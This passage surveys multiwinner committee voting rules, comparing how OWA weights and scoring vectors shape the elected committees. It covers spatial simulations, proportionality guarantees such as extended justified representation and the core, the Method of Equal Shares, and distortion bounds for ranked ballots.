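|---|---|
| 1 | a, f, c, g, h, e, b, d |
| 2 | c, e, g, h, a, f, b, d |
| 3 | a, f, c, h, g, e, b, d |
| 4 | d, e, h, g, a, f, b, c |
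| 5 | b, c, g, h, a, e, f, d |
| 6 | e, g, d, h, a, b, f, c |
| 7 | b, d, h, g, a, e, f, c |
| 8 | f, h, d, g, a, b, e, c |

SNTV elects {a, b}, Bloc elects {e, f} and k-Borda elects {g, h}. All three use constant weights, so only the vector differs. Candidates a and b are ranked first most often, e and f appear most often in the top two, and g and h are never ranked below fifth.

Chamberlin-Courant elects {c, d}. It uses the same vector as k-Borda, so the different result comes from the weights alone. Every voter ranks one of c and d in her top three and the other last. The rule counts only her favourite committee member, so the last place doesn't lower the committee's score. Under k-Borda, c and d have 23 points each, while g and h have 35 each.

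The weights (1, x) give every rule between these two. The committee {c, d} scores 46 for any x, because each voter's second member is worth 0 to her. The committee {g, h} scores 40 + 30x, while {a, g} and {a, h} each score 42 + 25x. No other committee comes first. {c, d} wins if x is below 0.16, which means that a voter's second member counts less than about a sixth as much as her first. {a, g} and {a, h} tie for first between 0.16 and 0.4, and {g, h} wins above 0.4. With harmonic weights, x is 0.5, so {g, h} wins, as it does under k-Borda.

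### Voters and candidates on a plane

Small examples can show that a difference is possible, but not how large it usually is. In *What Do Multiwinner Voting Rules Do?*, Elkind, Faliszewski and colleagues (2019) simulated elections with voters and candidates as points on a plane, whose two dimensions could represent views on, for example, taxation and immigration. Voters rank the candidates from nearest to farthest. Each election had 200 voters, 200 candidates and 20 seats. The researchers drew voters and candidates from the same distribution, and ran 10,000 elections for each rule under each of four distributions.

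They recorded where the winners were and made a map of their positions over all the elections. Since a map of many elections can hide lopsided results in single ones, they also counted the winners in each quarter of the plane and calculated the variance of the four counts. An even committee has five winners in each quarter and a variance of 0. The averages for five OWA rules were:

| Rule | Weights | Vector | Variance, uniform square | Variance, four clusters |
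|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNTV | Constant | Plurality | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| Bloc | Constant | k-approval | 17.8 | 9.7 |
| k-Borda | Constant | Borda | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Harmonic Borda | Harmonic | Borda | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Chamberlin-Courant | First only | Borda | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the variance is the average squared difference from five, a committee chosen at random would have a variance of 3.75. A split of 12, 4, 3 and 1 would have a variance of 17.5, so Bloc's committees were typically very lopsided.

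The first three rules differ only in their vectors. SNTV's map looked almost exactly like the distribution of the voters, as one might want for a parliament, but in single elections the rule picked candidates who happened to have many voters and few rivals nearby, and its variance was not much lower than a lottery's. The k-Borda winners formed a tight group at the centre. Elkind and colleagues consider this rule's high variance misleading, because a small shift in the group moves many winners from one quarter to another.

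Under Bloc, voters gave points only to their 20 nearest candidates, so candidates near the edge of the plane benefited from having fewer rivals. When most voters and candidates were near the centre, Bloc elected fewer people from the centre than from a ring around it, because central candidates took points from each other. The lopsided committees probably arose because neighbouring candidates appear in the top 20 of nearly the same voters, so they tend to win or lose together.

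The last three rules in the table share the Borda vector and differ only in their weights. The more concentrated the weights, the further apart the winners were. Harmonic Borda spread them fairly evenly over the central area but did not elect candidates with extreme positions. Chamberlin-Courant's winners covered nearly the whole plane, although its map had faint bands where candidates won more or less often than elsewhere. It did not elect close neighbours together, since a second candidate in the same place adds almost nothing to the committee's score. About 80% of its winners were the favourite committee member of 7 to 13 voters each, compared with ten under an equal division.

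Bloc and Chamberlin-Courant differ in both the weights and the vector. The study has no rule that combines the k-approval vector with harmonic or first-only weights, so it does not show whether better weights would fix Bloc's lopsidedness. The original 2017 version mislabelled its Harmonic Borda results as PAV with k approvals, which would have been such a rule. The 2019 version corrects the label.

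The maps also apply only to elections in which candidates resemble voters. Elkind and colleagues found similar patterns on a disc for committees of 10 and 30, except that Chamberlin-Courant's bands were much clearer with 10 seats.

### Three paths from k-Borda to Chamberlin-Courant

*Multiwinner Rules on Paths From k-Borda to Chamberlin–Courant* takes the same model and fills in the rules between its two ends. All the rules start from Borda points. One path uses best-t weights and reduces t from 20 to 1. Another uses the weights $1, 1/2^q, 1/3^q$ and so on, with q up to 5. The last path is not made of OWA rules. A voter with Borda points $b_1,\dots,b_k$ for the members contributes

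$$\left(b_1^p+\dots+b_k^p\right)^{1/p},$$

which is their sum when p is 1 and approaches the largest of them as p grows.

The researchers ran 5,000 elections for each rule on a uniform square. Finding the exact winners would have taken too long, so they used a search that repeatedly replaced one member at random and usually kept the change only if the score rose. They compared two maps of winners by treating each as a pile of sand and calculating how far the sand would have to move to turn one into the other.

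On two of the paths, the maps in the middle looked like Bloc's. With best-t weights, the central group of k-Borda opened into a ring before spreading out. The same happened more suddenly on the path with powers, where the maps resembled k-Borda's for p up to 4 and Bloc's for p from 5 to 17, then changed gradually into Chamberlin-Courant's. Changing the weights is therefore enough to produce a hole in the centre of the map, even without the k-approval vector. In single elections, however, the winners under the intermediate rules were spread much as their maps suggest, whereas Bloc's winners crowd into a few parts of the square and form a ring only when averaged over many elections.

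Harmonic weights and their relatives never produced the ring. Their maps spread outwards without becoming emptier in the centre, and resembled Chamberlin-Courant's more than Bloc's only when q was above 2. The size of the later weights helps to explain this. With 20 seats and q = 1, the weights after the first add up to 2.6, so the other committee members together can matter more to a voter than her favourite. These weights add up to 0.6 at q = 2 and only 0.04 at q = 5.

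The study also proves that the order of any two committees can reverse at most k − 1 times as q increases. With two seats, a committee that loses its lead over another therefore cannot regain it. In the eight-voter election, for example, {g, h} falls behind {c, d} as q increases and stays behind. With more seats, a committee may regain a lead it has lost, so a designer who increases q to get a more diverse committee may find that some increases do not help.

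### How many seats change

Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025) measured differences between elected committees directly in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*. Their elections had 50 voters, five to seven candidates and every possible number of seats below the number of candidates. They drew 25,000 elections of each size from each of 16 models of voters' preferences and from a mixture of them. The models ranged from completely random rankings to complete agreement. For rules that need approvals, each voter approved their top k candidates, so Bloc, PAV and Chamberlin-Courant all had the k-approval vector and differed only in their weights.

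The distance between two committees is the number of seats on which they differ, divided by the largest number on which they could differ. With seven candidates, the average distances between OWA rules were:

| Rules compared | What differs | Average distance |
|---|---|---|
| Bloc and PAV | Weights | 0.065 |
| Bloc and Chamberlin-Courant, careful tie-breaking | Weights | 0.144 |
| Bloc and Chamberlin-Courant, arbitrary tie-breaking | Weights, and how ties are broken | 0.487 |
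| k-Borda and Bloc | Vector | 0.248 |
| SNTV and Bloc | Vector | 0.417 |
| k-Borda and SNTV | Vector | 0.463 |
| k-Borda and PAV | Both | 0.255 |
| k-Borda and Chamberlin-Courant, careful tie-breaking | Both | 0.310 |

For comparison, a random committee had a distance of 0.714 from any of these rules.

The two versions of Chamberlin-Courant have the same vector and weights but break ties differently. When committees tie, the careful version chooses the one that gives the most voters a second approved member, then a third and so on. The other picks the tied committee that comes first in alphabetical order. The distance between the two versions was 0.440, about three times the distance between the careful version and Bloc. Most of the apparent effect of first-only weights in this study therefore comes from tie-breaking. In the grid, for example, 17 committees tie, and alphabetical order could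 choose any of them, depending on the candidates' names.

With careful tie-breaking, changing the vector had a larger effect than changing the weights. The distance between k-Borda and Bloc is the best evidence for this, because SNTV also produces ties. If all voters submit the same ranking, only one candidate has any first places, and SNTV fills the other seats arbitrarily. Every comparison with SNTV can also count as a change of vector alone, because the weights don't affect SNTV. The distance between SNTV and PAV was 0.429, almost the same as between SNTV and Bloc.

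The study does not establish that the vector generally matters more than the weights. With only seven candidates, committees have little room to differ, and the averages include elections with one seat, where Bloc, PAV, Chamberlin-Courant and SNTV are all the same rule. The study also never combines the Borda vector with concentrated weights. In the spatial elections, that combination replaced a tight central group with a committee covering most of the plane.

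The effect of the weights may depend on the vector. *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules* compares constant and harmonic weights under both the k-approval and Borda vectors, but only by parties' seat shares.

Caiata and colleagues also counted how often each rule violated 13 conditions from the voting literature. With seven candidates, the average violation rates were 2.1% for k-Borda, 3.9% for Bloc, 4.3% for PAV and 9.9% for SNTV. Chamberlin-Courant averaged 6.1% with careful tie-breaking and 19.5% without it. The rate for a random committee was 23.7%. These averages somewhat favour k-Borda and Bloc, because seven of the 13 conditions concern candidates with broad individual support.

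PAV can violate the fixed-majority criterion because its weights decrease, but it did so in only 0.4% of these elections. The rate for k-Borda was 1.1%. For Chamberlin-Courant, the rate was 2.4% with careful tie-breaking and 14.1% with alphabetical tie-breaking.

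## Proportional representation with harmonic weights

Harmonic weights are supposed to give a group with a third of the voters about a third of the seats. Several theorems support this for approval ballots. With numerical ballots, the weights can fail to produce this result if one group reports larger numbers than another. With rankings, the result depends on the intrinsic utility vector.

### Party lists and the D'Hondt method

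PAV is easiest to judge when every voter approves all the candidates of one party and nobody else. If a party has v supporters, its first seat adds v points to the PAV score, its second adds v/2, its third v/3 and so on. The highest-scoring committee therefore gives parties one seat for each of the k largest quotients. The D'Hondt method, which more than 40 countries use, allocates seats the same way. Brill and colleagues prove more generally that any non-increasing list of positive weights corresponds to a method that hands out seats one at a time by comparing quotients.

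In one of their examples, 100 voters fill ten seats, and four parties have 6, 7, 39 and 48 supporters. The parties' exact shares of the seats are 0.6, 0.7, 3.9 and 4.8. Different weights give these results:

| Weights | Seats for the four parties |
|---|---|
| Constant | 0, 0, 0, 10 |
| 1, 1/2, 1/3, ... (D'Hondt) | 0, 0, 4, 6 |
| 1, 1/3, 1/5, ... (Sainte-Laguë) | 1, 1, 4, 4 |
| 1, 1/4, 1/9, ... | 1, 1, 4, 4 |
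| 1, 0, 0, ... | At least one each, with a tie over the other six |

The argument for harmonic weights is that they never give a party fewer seats than its exact share rounded down. Brill and colleagues prove that no other OWA rule guarantees this. They also show that no OWA rule can guarantee in addition that a party never gets more than its share rounded up. In the table, harmonic weights exceed that limit by giving the largest party six seats for a share of 4.8, and the Sainte-Laguë method, which Norway, Sweden and New Zealand use, looks at least as fair.

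Two small elections show why the second weight has to be one half. In the first, one party has 4 supporters, four other parties have 7 each, and there are eight seats. That is four voters per seat, so the small party should get exactly one. If the second weight is 0.6, a second seat for a larger party adds 4.2 points, while the small party's first seat adds only 4, so the larger parties take all eight seats. In the second election, one party has 12 supporters, six others have 5 each, and there are seven seats. That is six voters per seat, so the large party should get two. If the second weight is 0.4, its second seat adds only 4.8 points, so each small party wins a seat first, leaving the large party with only one. The proof by Brill and colleagues uses larger and larger elections of these two kinds to show that the second weight must be 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on.

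A designer may also want to depart from proportionality. The weights 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on help small parties. They guarantee each party at least the number of seats, rounded down, that it would get if seats were divided in proportion to the square roots of the parties' votes. Replacing the first t harmonic weights with zeros hurts small parties, because a party then wins seats only if it has more than t/k of the votes cast for parties that win seats.

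### Groups without a party label

Approval ballots rarely divide so neatly into party lists, so a general test has to define groups by the ballots themselves. *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* (Aziz, Brill and colleagues, 2014) proposes one such test, extended justified representation. With n voters and k seats, each seat corresponds to n/k voters. If a group of at least ℓn/k voters all approve the same ℓ candidates, at least one voter in the group must approve at least ℓ of the winners.

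The guarantee covers only one member, but no rule can guarantee as much to every member. Suppose nine voters fill three seats with the ballots {a}, {a}, {a, b}, {b}, {b, c}, {c}, {c, d}, {d} and {d}. Each candidate has three supporters, which is enough for a seat. Each also has at least one supporter who approves nobody else, so satisfying every voter would take four seats.

The condition also benefits members other than the satisfied one. If that member leaves the group, the remaining members may still be numerous enough for the condition to guarantee one of them almost as many approved winners. According to *Optimal Average Satisfaction and Extended Justified Representation in Polynomial Time* (2017), the condition implies that members of such a group approve at least (ℓ − 1)/2 winners on average.

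PAV always satisfies extended justified representation. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) gives a short version of the standard argument. Suppose PAV elects a committee that violates the condition. Then there is a group of at least ℓn/k voters who all approve the same ℓ candidates, but each of them approves at most ℓ − 1 winners. At least one of these ℓ candidates, c, therefore has no seat. Adding c as an extra member raises the score by at least 1/ℓ for each voter in the group, and so by at least n/k in total.

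The committee now has k + 1 members. A voter who approves s of them loses 1/s if any one of those s leaves, so her losses over all possible departures add up to s × 1/s = 1. The losses of all voters therefore add up to at most n, and some member's departure lowers the score by at most n/(k + 1). That member can't be c, whose departure would lower the score by at least n/k. Replacing that member with c therefore raises the original committee's score, which contradicts the assumption that it had the highest score.

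Only harmonic weights make each voter's losses add up to 1. Aziz and colleagues prove that no other weights satisfy the condition. The elections with second weights of 0.6 and 0.4 both violate it.

### Equal benefit or equal control

Extended justified representation protects a group only through candidates whom all its members approve. *Proportional Participatory Budgeting with Cardinal Utilities* (Peters, Pierczyński and Skowron, 2020) gives an example of what this protection does not cover. Six voters fill twelve seats. The first three voters all approve c1, c2 and c3, and each also approves one candidate whom nobody else approves. The other three voters each approve three candidates whom nobody else approves. PAV elects the three shared candidates and the nine candidates of the last three voters, so every voter has three approved winners. But the first three voters are half the electorate,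 and half the seats would be enough to elect all six of their candidates, which would give each of these voters four approved winners.

Whether this is unfair depends on what voters should share equally. PAV gives them equal numbers of approved winners, but half the voters fill only a quarter of the seats because they agree, so fewer seats are enough to satisfy them.

People who think voters should have equal control over seats can appeal to a stronger condition, the core. A committee is in the core if no group of at least tn/k voters could name t candidates such that every voter in the group approves more of them than of the winners. Peters (2025) proves in *The Core of Approval-Based Committee Elections with Few Seats* that PAV committees are always in the core when there are up to seven seats. With eight seats, at least one of the committees tied for first under PAV is in the core.

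Becker, Greger and Peters (2026) proved in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* that every approval election has a core committee, which had been an open question. They interpret PAV as a system of payments in which each voter has a budget of 1. A voter with s approved winners pays 1/(s + 1) to each of them and keeps 1/(s + 1) in reserve. In the twelve-seat election, each shared candidate collects 3 × 1/4 = 0.75, which is more than the n/k = 0.5 that a seat is worth.

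Their new rule, the harmonic entropy rule, caps the total each winner can receive at n/k and otherwise favours even payments. Under this cap, the first three voters could pay the shared candidates at most 1.5 in total. At least one of them would then have 0.5 or more left, enough to justify a seat for her own fourth candidate.

### Harmonic weights on numerical ballots

With numerical ballots, harmonic weights can leave half the voters without a candidate they value on the committee. Suppose two voters elect a committee of two. The first values a1 and a2 at 10 each, the second values b1 and b2 at 1 each, and each values the other's candidates at 0. The committee {a1, a2} scores 10 + 5 = 15, and {a1, b1} scores 10 + 1 = 11, so the first voter's candidates win both seats. If both voters had used utilities of 0 and 1, the scores would be 1.5 and 2, and each voter would get one candidate on the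 committee.

With party lists, v supporters who value their candidates at r count as vr votes in the D'Hondt method, so seats are proportional to total utility instead of the number of voters. With more seats and enough candidates, the first voter would take the first nine seats, and the two voters would tie for the tenth. Other positive weights don't prevent this. If the second weight is x, the first voter takes both seats in the original election once her utilities are more than 1/x times as large as the second voter's.

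Because the problem comes from the scale, normalising the utilities fixes it here, but not in general. Suppose ten voters value a1 and a2 at 10. Another ten value b1 and b2 at 1, and each also values a personal favourite, whom nobody else cares about, at 10. Everyone's utilities run from 0 to 10, so normalising to unit range doesn't change the result. With two seats, {a1, a2} scores 150 and {a1, b1} only 110. Under unit sum, {a1, a2} still wins by 7.5 to about 5.8. The second group makes up half the electorate and agrees on b1 and b2, but gets no seat because each member likes someone else much more.

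Peters and colleagues argue that no adaptation of PAV to numerical utilities satisfies their proportionality conditions. They propose a different procedure, now known as the Method of Equal Shares. Each voter receives a budget of k/n, and each candidate costs 1. Voters pay for a candidate at a common price per unit of utility, except that a voter who can't afford her share pays whatever she has left. The method repeatedly elects the candidate with the lowest price per unit, and stops when no remaining candidate's supporters can cover the cost.

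In the election with two voters, each has a budget of 1. The first buys a1 and has nothing left for a2, so the second can buy b1. In the election with twenty voters, the first ten spend their whole budget on one of their candidates. The others can't afford their personal favourites alone, so they pool their money and buy b1 or b2. Large utilities affect how voters divide the cost of a candidate and which candidate is elected first, but they never give a voter a larger budget.

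The Method of Equal Shares satisfies a numerical version of extended justified representation. For any group of voters large enough for t seats and any t candidates, the required total is the sum of the lowest utilities that any member gives each candidate. At least one member must get this total from the committee, or must get more than it if one more of the t candidates is added. In the election with twenty voters, {a1, a2} fails this test. All members of the second group value b1 at 1, so the required total for b1 alone is 1. They get 0 from the committee, and adding b1 would only bring them to 1.

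The method can leave seats empty. If two voters approve different candidates for a single seat, each voter has only half the price of a candidate, so neither candidate can be elected. Peters and colleagues suggest replacing zero utilities with tiny positive ones, so that voters eventually contribute to candidates they don't care about.

No rule that uses numerical utilities can always choose a committee in the core, because the core can be empty. In another example from Peters and colleagues, six voters fill three seats. Three of the voters care only about c1, c2 and c3. The first prefers c1 to c2, the second c2 to c3 and the third c3 to c1, and each gives zero utility to the remaining candidate. The other three voters have the same pattern of preferences over three other candidates. At least one of these two groups gets at most one of its candidates. If the first group gets only c1, its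 second and third voters would both rather have c3, and two of the six voters are enough to claim one of the three seats. Every committee faces an objection of this kind, so the core is empty.

There is also a proposal closer to PAV. For a losing candidate c, Skowron adds up

$$\frac{u_i(c)}{u_i(S)+u_i(c)}$$

over all voters who give c a positive utility, where $u_i(S)$ is voter i's total utility from the committee S. The rule elects the committee whose strongest losing candidate has the lowest sum. On approval ballots, a voter with s approved winners contributes 1/(s + 1), which is the amount that c would add to her PAV score. Multiplying all of one voter's utilities by the same number doesn't change the fraction, so this rule needs no common scale.

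With the twenty voters, b1 has a sum of 10 if the committee is {a1, a2}. If the committee is {a1, b1}, no losing candidate's sum exceeds 5. A committee satisfies a form of justified representation if every losing candidate's sum is below n/k, but Skowron does not prove that every election with numerical utilities has such a committee.

None of these guarantees would help the first three voters in the twelve-seat election. To help them, a condition would have to use each member's total utility from the group's proposal instead of the lowest utility for each candidate. *Strengthening Proportionality in Participatory Budgeting with Additive Utilities* (Neoh and Teh, 2026) extends a condition of this stronger kind to numerical utilities, again up to one candidate.

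### Harmonic weights on rankings

Rankings put all voters on the same scale, so no group can gain seats by reporting larger numbers. But the vector now affects how large a group must be to win a seat. Suppose the supporters of party A rank the candidates a1, a2, b1, b2, the supporters of party B rank them b1, b2, a1, a2, and there are two seats. If p is the share of voters who support A, the average scores per voter with harmonic weights are:

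| Vector | {a1, a2} | {a1, b1} | A takes both seats if |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-approval | 1.5p | 1 | p > 2/3 |
| Borda | 1 + 3p | 3.5 | p > 5/6 |

If a2 replaces b1, A's supporters gain 0.5 points each under either vector. B's supporters lose 1 point each under the 2-approval vector and 2.5 points each under the Borda vector, so the Borda vector protects the smaller party better here.

This protection depends on each party's supporters agreeing on its best candidate. Suppose instead that each party's supporters split evenly over the order of a1 and a2, and also over the order of b1 and b2. A committee with one member from each party now gives a voter 2.75 Borda points on average, because her party's winner is her second choice half the time. Party A then wins both seats if it has more than 7/12 of the voters. The 2-approval vector gives a voter's top two candidates the same score, so its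 threshold stays at 2/3.

Harmonic numbers can also go into the vector instead of the weights. Janson describes such a rule in *Thresholds quantifying proportionality criteria for election methods* (2018) and calls it the harmonic Borda method, although it isn't the Harmonic Borda rule defined earlier. Thomas Hare, who later developed the single transferable vote, proposed it in 1857. A voter gives 1 point to her first choice, 1/2 to her second, 1/3 to her third and so on, and the candidates with the most points win. If a party's v supporters list only its candidates, all in the same order, these receive v, v/2, v/3 and so on, and the result is the same as under D'Hondt. But this rule, too, relies on agreement about the order. The next table shows the share of voters that A must exceed to take both seats, with Hare's voters ranking only their own party's candidates:

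| Rule | Supporters agree on the order | Supporters split evenly |
|---|---|---|
| PAV with the 2-approval vector | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Harmonic Borda | 5/6 | 7/12 |
| k-Borda | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Hare's rule | 2/3 | 1/2 |

A common test of proportionality for rankings is proportionality for solid coalitions. If at least ℓn/k voters rank the same set of candidates above everyone else, in any order, then at least ℓ of those candidates must win, or all of them if there are fewer than ℓ. Harmonic Borda can fail this test. Suppose half the voters rank six candidates a1, a2, x1, x2, x3, b1, and the other half rank them b1, a1, a2, x1, x2, x3. With two seats, b1 must win to satisfy the test. But for each pair of voters, one from each half, {a1, a2} scores 12.5 points and {a1, b1} only 12. Choosing {a1, a2} denies the second half the candidate they all rank first, though some people would see it as a reasonable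 compromise because those voters rank both winners just below b1.

Peters and colleagues show that the Method of Equal Shares passes the test if rankings are suitably converted. Voters first pay only for their first choices, then also for their second choices, and so on. Here each half of the voters has enough money for one seat, so a1 and b1 win.

### Experiments with parties

Boratyn and Stolicki, in *Allocation Proportionality of OWA-Based Committee Scoring Rules*, tested how close six rules come to proportionality between parties. They ran simulations with 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 parties and between 1 and 24 seats per district. Each district had 1,024 voters, and each party had as many candidates in a district as the district had seats. For each combination of settings, they ran 256 experiments with at least 128 seats in total, spread over 32 to 128 districts.

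They concentrate on spatial elections like those on the plane described earlier, but with parties. Each party has a random position on a line or in a square, and its candidates are scattered around it. To make districts differ, the simulation shifts all voters in a district by the same random amount.

To judge the results, Boratyn and Stolicki need to know how many seats each party should get. They use the aggregate party score, which is the total intrinsic utility that voters' rankings give to the party's candidates, divided by the total for all candidates. If $\psi_i$ is party i's score, averaged over districts, and $q_i$ is its share of the seats, they measure the mismatch by the divergence

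$$D=\sum_i \psi_i\ln\frac{\psi_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero if every party's seat share equals its score, and infinite if a party with a positive score gets no seats. In the paper's example, six of ten voters support party A and four support party B, and each party runs two candidates for three seats. A gets 34 Borda points and B gets 26, so A's score is its share of the points, 56.7%. A wins two of the three seats, and the divergence is about 0.022.

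The main results were:

| Rule | How proportional it was |
|---|---|
| PAV with the k-approval vector | Usually the most proportional, with no significant bias, and better with more seats |
| SNTV | Best at an intermediate number of seats; above that, favours smaller parties |
| Chamberlin-Courant | Nearly as good as PAV with many parties, but can become much worse in large districts |
| Harmonic Borda | Varies; with few parties, sometimes worse than Bloc, especially in two dimensions |
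| Bloc | Favours large parties, but less than k-Borda |
| k-Borda | Usually the least proportional; favours large parties, however many seats there are |

The paper is inconsistent about Chamberlin-Courant. According to its opening list of contributions, the rule can strongly favour small parties, especially when there are few parties and many seats, but according to its discussion of the results, the rule can concentrate seats in fewer parties when districts are large.

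The poor results for Harmonic Borda are probably related to disagreement within parties. A party's candidates stand at slightly different positions, so its supporters rank them in different orders. A's threshold fell from 5/6 to 7/12 in this situation. The k-approval vector is less sensitive to such disagreement, because a voter who ranks all of her party's candidates first gives each of them one point, whatever order she ranks them in.

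However, the study does not measure all six rules against the same standard, because a party's score depends on the rule's vector. In the example with ten voters, A's fair share of the seats is 60% with the plurality vector, 56.7% with Borda and 53.3% with 3-approval. The differences are much larger if three parties compete for 24 seats and every voter ranks all of party A's candidates first, then all of B's and then all of C's. With the k-approval vector, A's fair share is all 24 seats, so a rule that gives A every seat counts as perfectly proportional. With the Borda vector, the same rule counts as strongly biased, because A's fair share is only 56% and C's is 11%, although every voter ranks C's candidates last.

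Boratyn and Stolicki argue that rankings have no neutral equivalent of a vote count. With three seats, a candidate whom two voters rank first and fourth does better under SNTV than one whom they both rank second, but worse under k-Borda, so no single measure of support can agree with both rules. (The paper's example uses PAV with the k-approval vector instead of SNTV, but the candidate ranked second by both voters also does better under PAV.) Boratyn and Stolicki leave the weights out of the score because they see the vector as describing the votes, and the weights as describing how committee members combine. A version of the score that included weights led to similar conclusions. With the plurality vector, the score is the share of voters who rank one of the party's candidates first.

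These are good reasons to have a score for each vector, but not to compare rules across vectors. Boratyn and Stolicki suggest fixing one vector, such as plurality or Borda, to judge rules outside the OWA family, and the same approach would work for all six rules here. Until someone does this, the most reliable comparisons are between rules that share a vector. PAV was usually more proportional than Bloc, and Harmonic Borda was more proportional than k-Borda, so replacing constant weights with harmonic ones improved proportionality under both vectors.

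## What is lost with rankings and what is risked with numbers

Suppose four voters fill two seats from the candidates a, b, c and d. Voter 1 ranks a first, voter 2 ranks b first, voter 3 ranks c first and voter 4 ranks d first. Each voter's utilities add up to 1, and only her favourite committee member counts. Two of the voters are keen, which means that their first choice is worth 1 to them and everyone else 0. The other two are indifferent and value all four candidates at 1/4. The rankings don't show which voters are keen, but the welfare of each committee depends on it:

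| Committee | Welfare if voters 1 and 2 are keen | Welfare if voters 3 and 4 are keen |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b} | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| One of a and b, one of c and d | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| {c, d} | 0.5 | 2.5 |

A deterministic rule that uses only rankings must elect the same committee in both cases. In at least one case, that committee gets at most 1.5 of the 2.5 available points. Splitting the seats seems safe in these two cases, but it can do badly if a different pair of voters is keen. If the rule elects {a, c} and voters 2 and 4 are keen, welfare is 0.5 again. For every committee, some utilities consistent with the rankings give another committee five times the welfare.

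Distortion measures this kind of loss. If R stands for the voters' rankings, f(R) for the committee that rule f elects, and W(S, u) for the welfare of committee S under utilities u, the distortion of f is

$$\text{dist}(f)=\sup_{R}\;\sup_{u\text{ consistent with }R}\;\frac{\max_S W(S,u)}{W(f(R),u)}.$$

A distortion of 1 means that the rule never loses welfare. For a rule that uses a lottery, the denominator is the expected welfare. In the example, drawing one of the six committees at random gives an expected welfare of 1.5 whichever two voters are keen, so the ratio falls from 5 to 1.67.

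The ratio also depends on the weights. With weights (1, x), a committee that contains neither keen voter's favourite is worth (1 + x)/2, and the best committee is worth 2 points more. The ratio is therefore 1 + 4/(1 + x), which is 5 for first-only weights, 3.67 for harmonic weights and 3 for constant weights.

### How much ranked ballots can lose

Caragiannis, Nath and colleagues (2017), in *Subset Selection Via Implicit Utilitarian Voting*, bound the distortion of ranked committee rules. They assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1 and that she benefits only from her favourite committee member (best-representative utility). Let m be the number of candidates and k the number of seats. A larger version of the four-voter example shows that no deterministic rule can have a distortion below 1 + m if at most half the candidates win. For small committees they prove a stronger lower bound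 of 1 + m(m − 3k)/(6k), which is about 284 for 100 candidates and five seats.

They use SNTV to show what rankings can guarantee. A voter's favourite candidate is worth at least 1/m to her, because her m utilities add up to 1. SNTV elects the k candidates with the most first places, who together have at least nk/m of them, so its committee is worth at least nk/m². No committee is worth more than n, so the ratio is at most m²/k, or 2,000 in the example. Caragiannis and colleagues tighten the bound to 1 + m(m − k)/k, or 1,901. The simpler argument also covers every non-increasing list of weights that starts with 1, because further members can only add to a voter's benefit and her total can't exceed 1.

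SNTV does well by this measure because only first place guarantees a candidate any utility. A committee that contains nobody's first choice could give no utility, since all voters might care only about their favourites. In the earlier election with eight voters, k-Borda elects {g, h}, whom every voter ranks fifth or higher and nobody ranks first, so its distortion is unbounded. This is as much a reason to be careful with distortion as a reason to avoid k-Borda, since many people would be happy with a committee that every voter ranks fairly high.

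Ballots that list a voter's favourites without ordering them can be much worse than rankings. In *Preference Elicitation For Participatory Budgeting*, Benadè, Procaccia and colleagues study elections in which projects have costs and voters benefit from every funded project (additive utility). One type of ballot asks each voter to name the best set of projects that fits the budget. If all projects cost the same, this is a list of her k favourites, the same information that Bloc uses. Suppose there are ten candidates, five seats and 252 voters, one for each possible list of five. Whatever committee wins, only one voter listed exactly those five. Each of the other 251 listed at least one loser and might care only about that candidate. If the remaining voter is indifferent between all ten, the elected committee is worth 0.5 in total and the five losers are worth 251.5, which is 503 times as much.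 With full rankings, SNTV would keep the ratio to at most 20.

Lotteries have much lower distortion than deterministic rules. A committee drawn at random includes each candidate with probability k/m, so its expected welfare is at least k/m of the best possible. With 100 candidates and five seats, this limits the distortion to 20 even though the draw ignores the ballots, while every deterministic ranked rule has a distortion of at least 284. Caragiannis and colleagues also prove that no lottery based on rankings has a distortion below 5.8 in this case.

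For additive utility, Bhaskar, Dani and Ghosh (2018), in *Truthful and Near-Optimal Mechanisms for Welfare Maximization in Multi-Winner Elections*, give a ranked lottery whose distortion grows no faster than √(m log m). Growth rates can mislead at realistic sizes, however. The guarantee they prove is 4√(m log m), or about 86 for 100 candidates, so a random committee of five has a better one. The main results for ranked ballots are:

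| Committee utility | Deterministic rules | Lotteries |
|---|---|---|
| Best representative (Caragiannis and colleagues) | Grows like m²/k for small committees | At least √m/2 for up to about √m seats; at most m/k |
| Additive (Bhaskar and colleagues) | Not studied | At most of order √(m log m); at least of order √m with one seat |
| Additive, with costs and a budget (Benadè and colleagues) | Of order m² | At most of order √m log m |

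All of these bounds assume that each voter's utilities add up to 1. Another line of research treats voters and candidates as points in space and measures a voter's dissatisfaction by her distance from the committee. *The Metric Distortion of Multiwinner Voting* (2022) extends this approach to committees. The distortion depends heavily on how that distance is defined. According to *Bi-Criteria Metric Distortion* (2024), no deterministic ranked rule has bounded distortion if only the closest committee member counts. If the distances to all members count, filling the seats by repeatedly applying a good single-winner rule keeps the distortion to at most 3, as *Distortion of Multi-Winner Elections on the Line Metric* (2024) notes.

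When only the closest committee member counts, rankings may not contain enough information to choose the best committee. Four candidates, a1, a2, b1 and b2, compete for three seats, and there is one voter at each candidate's location. The voters at a1 and a2 rank both a-candidates above both b-candidates, and the other two voters do the reverse. If b1 and b2 share a location while a1 and a2 are some distance apart, leaving out b1 still gives every voter a committee member at their location, but leaving out a1 leaves a voter without a nearby member. The same rankings are also possible if a1 and a2 share a location and b1 and b2 are apart. So whichever candidate the rule leaves out, its committee may have a positive cost when the best committee's cost is zero.

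### Asking about a few thresholds

A designer can ask for some information about strength of preference without asking for exact numbers. *The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* studies ballots with t thresholds, which the designer fixes in advance for all voters. Each voter sorts the candidates into t + 1 groups according to the thresholds that their utilities reach. Benadè and colleagues suggest asking voters to imagine dividing 1,000 points among the candidates, then to mark everyone who would get at least, say, 100.

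The paper again assumes that each voter's utilities add up to 1, but it allows many kinds of committee utility. A voter's benefit can be any normalised monotone symmetric norm of her utilities for the members. This means that:

- it is zero only if every member is worth zero to her
- it never falls when one of the utilities rises
- it doesn't depend on the order in which the utilities are listed
- doubling all the utilities doubles it
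- the benefit from two lists added together is at most the sum of their separate benefits
- a single member worth x, with all others worth zero, gives a benefit of x.

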